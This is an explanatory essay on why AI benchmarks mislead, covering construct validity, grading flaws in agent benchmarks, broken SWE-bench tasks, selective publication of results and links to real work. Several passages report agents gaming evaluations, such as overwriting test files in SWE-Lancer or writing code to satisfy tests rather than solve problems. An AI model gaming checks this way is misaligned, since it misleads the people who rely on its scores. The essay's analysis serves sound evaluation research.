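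*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The extrapolated horizons came from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. The gap therefore combines the error in that conversion, the extension beyond METR's longest tasks, and the difference between test tasks and real research. We cannot tell from the ratios alone how much each contributes.

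## When does a narrow set of benchmarks mislead about broad ability or real work?

Testing more tasks reduces random error, but not an error that all the tasks share. Suppose a company wants to know how often a model does office tasks well. A program can mark 30% of these tasks, and a person has to judge the rest. The model does well on 80% of the tasks that a program can mark and 40% of the others, so it does well on 52% overall. An evaluator who tests 1,000 tasks that a program can mark will report about 80%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Testing 100,000 would narrow that margin, but the estimate would still be about 28 points too high.

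A grader that passes bad work causes the same kind of error, and so does a developer that publishes only the benchmarks its model does well on.

### Measuring the ability in the benchmark's name

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues criticised researchers for treating a few benchmarks, such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language, as milestones on the way to general ability. They argued that any dataset covers particular tasks that particular people chose, so a high score on it cannot establish general ability.

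Their objection concerns construct validity. Kearns describes two checks on it that go back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two mathematics tests correlate at 0.9 with each other and also with a reading test, their agreement is no evidence that they measure mathematics in particular. Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models because almost all their scores rise together, and it was poor for the commonsense benchmarks that Gevers and Daelemans studied.

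In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark makers deal with these problems. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for language model benchmarks and used GPT-4o mini to discard unsuitable papers. Experts screened the remaining 522 and kept 445, and a team of 29 answered the same questions about each.

In their review, Bean and colleagues distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from its task and scoring method. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve school word problems, and an answer is scored as correct if it exactly matches the right number. A benchmark can fail because its task doesn't require the phenomenon or because its scoring doesn't detect success at the task. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but find the case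 for using it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning less clear.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Picks at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
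| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Few benchmarks use random sampling, and Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition, to show why that matters. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers offered no evidence of its validity, but users then have to find that evidence themselves.

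One way to get such evidence is to write tasks on which the ability and the likely shortcut lead to different answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to four models, one of them in two modes, without giving examples. The rules combined features that are rare or absent in real text, so familiar word patterns often pointed to the wrong output. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model. This is good evidence that the models can act on the content of an instruction, but it doesn't show how often they do so on ordinary tasks, where the shortcut and the instruction usually lead to the same answer.

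### Why checkable questions dominate

Popular benchmarks of general ability cover a limited range of subjects. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined five benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of the 2025 model announcements they studied. GPQA Diamond is 90% chemistry and physics. Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics and only 9% humanities and social sciences combined.

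Baack and colleagues describe such benchmarks as mostly about science and mathematics, but in their own count across all five benchmarks, science, technology and engineering account for only 42% of the questions, the humanities and social sciences for 19%, and law for 7%. Benchmarks with more questions have more weight in this count, so GPQA Diamond hardly affects it.

Their stronger objection is that all five benchmarks distinguish reasoning from knowledge without defining the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam use questions intended to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. But a question can be hard to look up merely because few people have written about the subject, even if the reasoning is simple. GPQA was also originally created not for its current use but to provide hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI when they can't easily check its answers.

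Questions with one checkable answer are common largely because they are easy to mark. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and only 13.0% used human ratings. Mathematics and programming also have sources, such as annual competitions, that supply both problems and ways to check the answers. Baack and colleagues class ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as at least partly tests of mathematics.

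The same automatic checks can supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so models may improve fastest on the kinds of task in benchmarks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a benchmark of checkable tasks becomes less representative over time even if nobody changes it. Suppose the office model improves from 80% to 95% on the checkable work and from 40% to 45% on the rest. The benchmark score rises by 15 points, but the average across all the work rises by only 8.

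A benchmark can lose its value when developers train on tasks that closely resemble it. In the alignment study *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test of ethical dilemmas improved their scores on that test, but not their results on separate audits. Broader training, such as practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas, carried over better. An evaluator with only the scores from the original test could not have told which kind of training had improved the models' general behaviour.

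### When the scoring credits the wrong thing

In tests of agents, a program usually inspects the final result, such as a changed file or a booked flight. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for such a test. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question (task validity), and the program should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task (outcome validity). Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting results.

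| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | A cheating agent can score 100% |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an AI grader that nobody had validated | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
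| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

On the airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, less than the idle agent. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much an agent could gain from the flaw, but not how much the flaw raised the scores of agents that tried to do the work. The KernelBench figure is more direct evidence, because it comes from re-examining programs that an AI system wrote. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for their popularity and variety, so seven in ten is not an estimate of how common such flaws are in agent benchmarks generally.

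The same benchmark can both overstate and understate ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of what agents did on τ-bench Airline and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks led the benchmark to understate, by nearly 50%, how often leading agents could succeed in all five attempts at a task. They recommend reading such records routinely, because a pass or a fail does not show how the agent reached that result.

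The effect of a faulty grader on scores depends on how often it passes incorrect solutions and rejects correct ones. Suppose it passes 95% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that solves 60% of the tasks will score 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30%, or 69%, and a model that solves 80% will score 82%. The ranking is right, but the measured gap is 13 points when the real gap is 20.

The ranking can also be wrong if the models fail in different ways. Suppose model A solves 60% of the tasks, and half of its incorrect solutions pass because it writes code to satisfy the tests. Model B solves 70%, and only 5% of its incorrect solutions pass. If the grader again accepts 95% of correct solutions, A scores 77% and B scores 68%.

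### Broken tasks in a benchmark of real bugs

Scoring a benchmark well takes a lot of care, as SWE-bench Verified shows. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes hidden tests. OpenAI created it by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing those found to be faulty. Even so, Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems are flawed.

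OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

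OpenAI selected problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are broken. These problems matter more as models improve. When the best model scored 80.9%, it failed only 19% of the problems, and broken problems could have accounted for most of those failures. They may have accounted for fewer, because some models passed broken problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling details from the project's published release notes.

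OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict and others too lax. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are lax or because the model found, memorised or guessed what the tests required.

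### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Even a test that checks the right behaviour may leave out things that matter in real work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested whether the software's maintainers would accept solutions that pass the automatic tests. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all but 31 had passed the automatic tests.

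The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

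Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests on almost the same number of problems, 61 and 60 of the 95, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

METR's margin of error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. The 68% baseline comes from 47 solutions, so its standard error is about 7 points. If the true baseline were 61% or 75%, the model that scored 34% would have an adjusted score of 56% or 45%. Still, the gap appeared in all three projects and is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

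METR's and OpenAI's findings don't necessarily conflict, even though METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems on which they checked failed attempts. That result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 18%, and the two groups checked different things. OpenAI looked for tests that *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular solutions that had failed, many of which were probably just wrong.

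METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the faults, and the models are now old. The result is therefore better evidence about what the SWE-bench score means than about how well current models program.

### Which results developers publish

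Developers choose which results to announce. Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements would often find few benchmarks in common.

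Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others put it under headings such as reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also seemed willing to use a benchmark with known errors. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in announcements that year came after that report.

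Choosing which benchmarks to publish can create a large apparent lead even when every published score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 50 benchmarks, but the gap between them varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer publishes only the ten benchmarks where its model does best relative to the other, its model will appear to lead by about 7 points. Testing both models on new questions from those ten benchmarks would not remove the lead, because the developer's model does better on them. Readers would need the other 40 results to see that the two models are equal on average.

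Baack and colleagues cannot show how often this happens, because they saw only what developers published. Developers might highlight different benchmarks for innocent reasons, such as when one model is meant for programming and another for images. But this variety makes selection hard to detect. Developers could reduce suspicion by committing to a list of benchmarks before they test a model, or by publishing every result. Buyers can instead rely on a third party that runs the same suite on every model.

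### What people infer from a success

People may draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete set of results, because they expect a model's abilities to be related in the same way as a person's. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly add fractions, but a language model that solves those problems might still make mistakes when adding fractions.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people's beliefs about success on one question changed after they learned the result on another. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' strengths often didn't match their expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions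 that people chose to give it.

A stronger model can produce less net benefit than a weaker one because people trust it with more. Suppose people use a weak model for 20 questions and it gets 19 right. A stronger model impresses them, so they use it for 80 and it gets 68 right. If each right answer adds 1 and each mistake subtracts 5, the weak model produces a net benefit of 14 and the stronger one only 8.

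Narrow benchmarks are more misleading when a model's failures are unpredictable. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The reliability measure combined how consistently a model did the same task, how well it handled changes such as rewording, and whether its confidence matched its results. Most agents could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so a user could not rely on them to ask for help.

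The Princeton researchers call these findings preliminary because they cover few benchmarks, but their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it works alone. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and a benchmark that counts passes would score them the same as any other failure.

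### How well do benchmarks predict real work?

Benchmarks have been useful despite these faults. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* treats them as a driver of progress worth preserving. Scores on a broad suite also predict scores on many other tests, and Ndzomga found that rankings of agents hold up well even when predictions of their exact scores do not. METR also accepts using benchmarks to compare models, but it objects to reading a 60% score as the share of real problems a model can solve.

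Tests that imitate paid work allow a more direct check. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole, so the answers need not be ones a program can mark. OpenAI admits that this is resource-intensive. The tasks are still self-contained, with instructions and files supplied at the start, whereas employees often have to work out what a client wants. METR suspects that its own findings also apply to GDPval-AA, a version that an AI model grades.

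Zhu's is the best comparison so far between ordinary benchmarks and tests of this kind. An average of other benchmarks, a few of them also work benchmarks, explained 77% of the variation in models' scores on the work benchmark. That is a strong relationship, but prediction errors can still be sizeable. If scores on the work benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the predictions will typically be off by about 7.

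This comparison is still between one benchmark and another, and a study of people at work gave a less encouraging result. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The two results are compatible because solving a well-described problem alone is a different task from helping an expert with a project they know well. The benchmark score gave no indication of the slowdown, although the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools because models have improved enormously since then.

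Better models may also take a long time to change how much work gets done. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the effects of AI more than its capabilities do. If they are right, even a perfect measure of ability would predict productivity poorly.

A company can test directly whether a model can do the company's work. It could have the model do 100 jobs drawn at random from the past year, under normal conditions, and ask the staff who usually approve such work to judge the results. If they accept 60, the 95% interval for the share of all that year's jobs they would accept runs from 50% to 69%. That is much wider than the interval from 1,000 benchmark tasks, but it applies to the work the company cares about.
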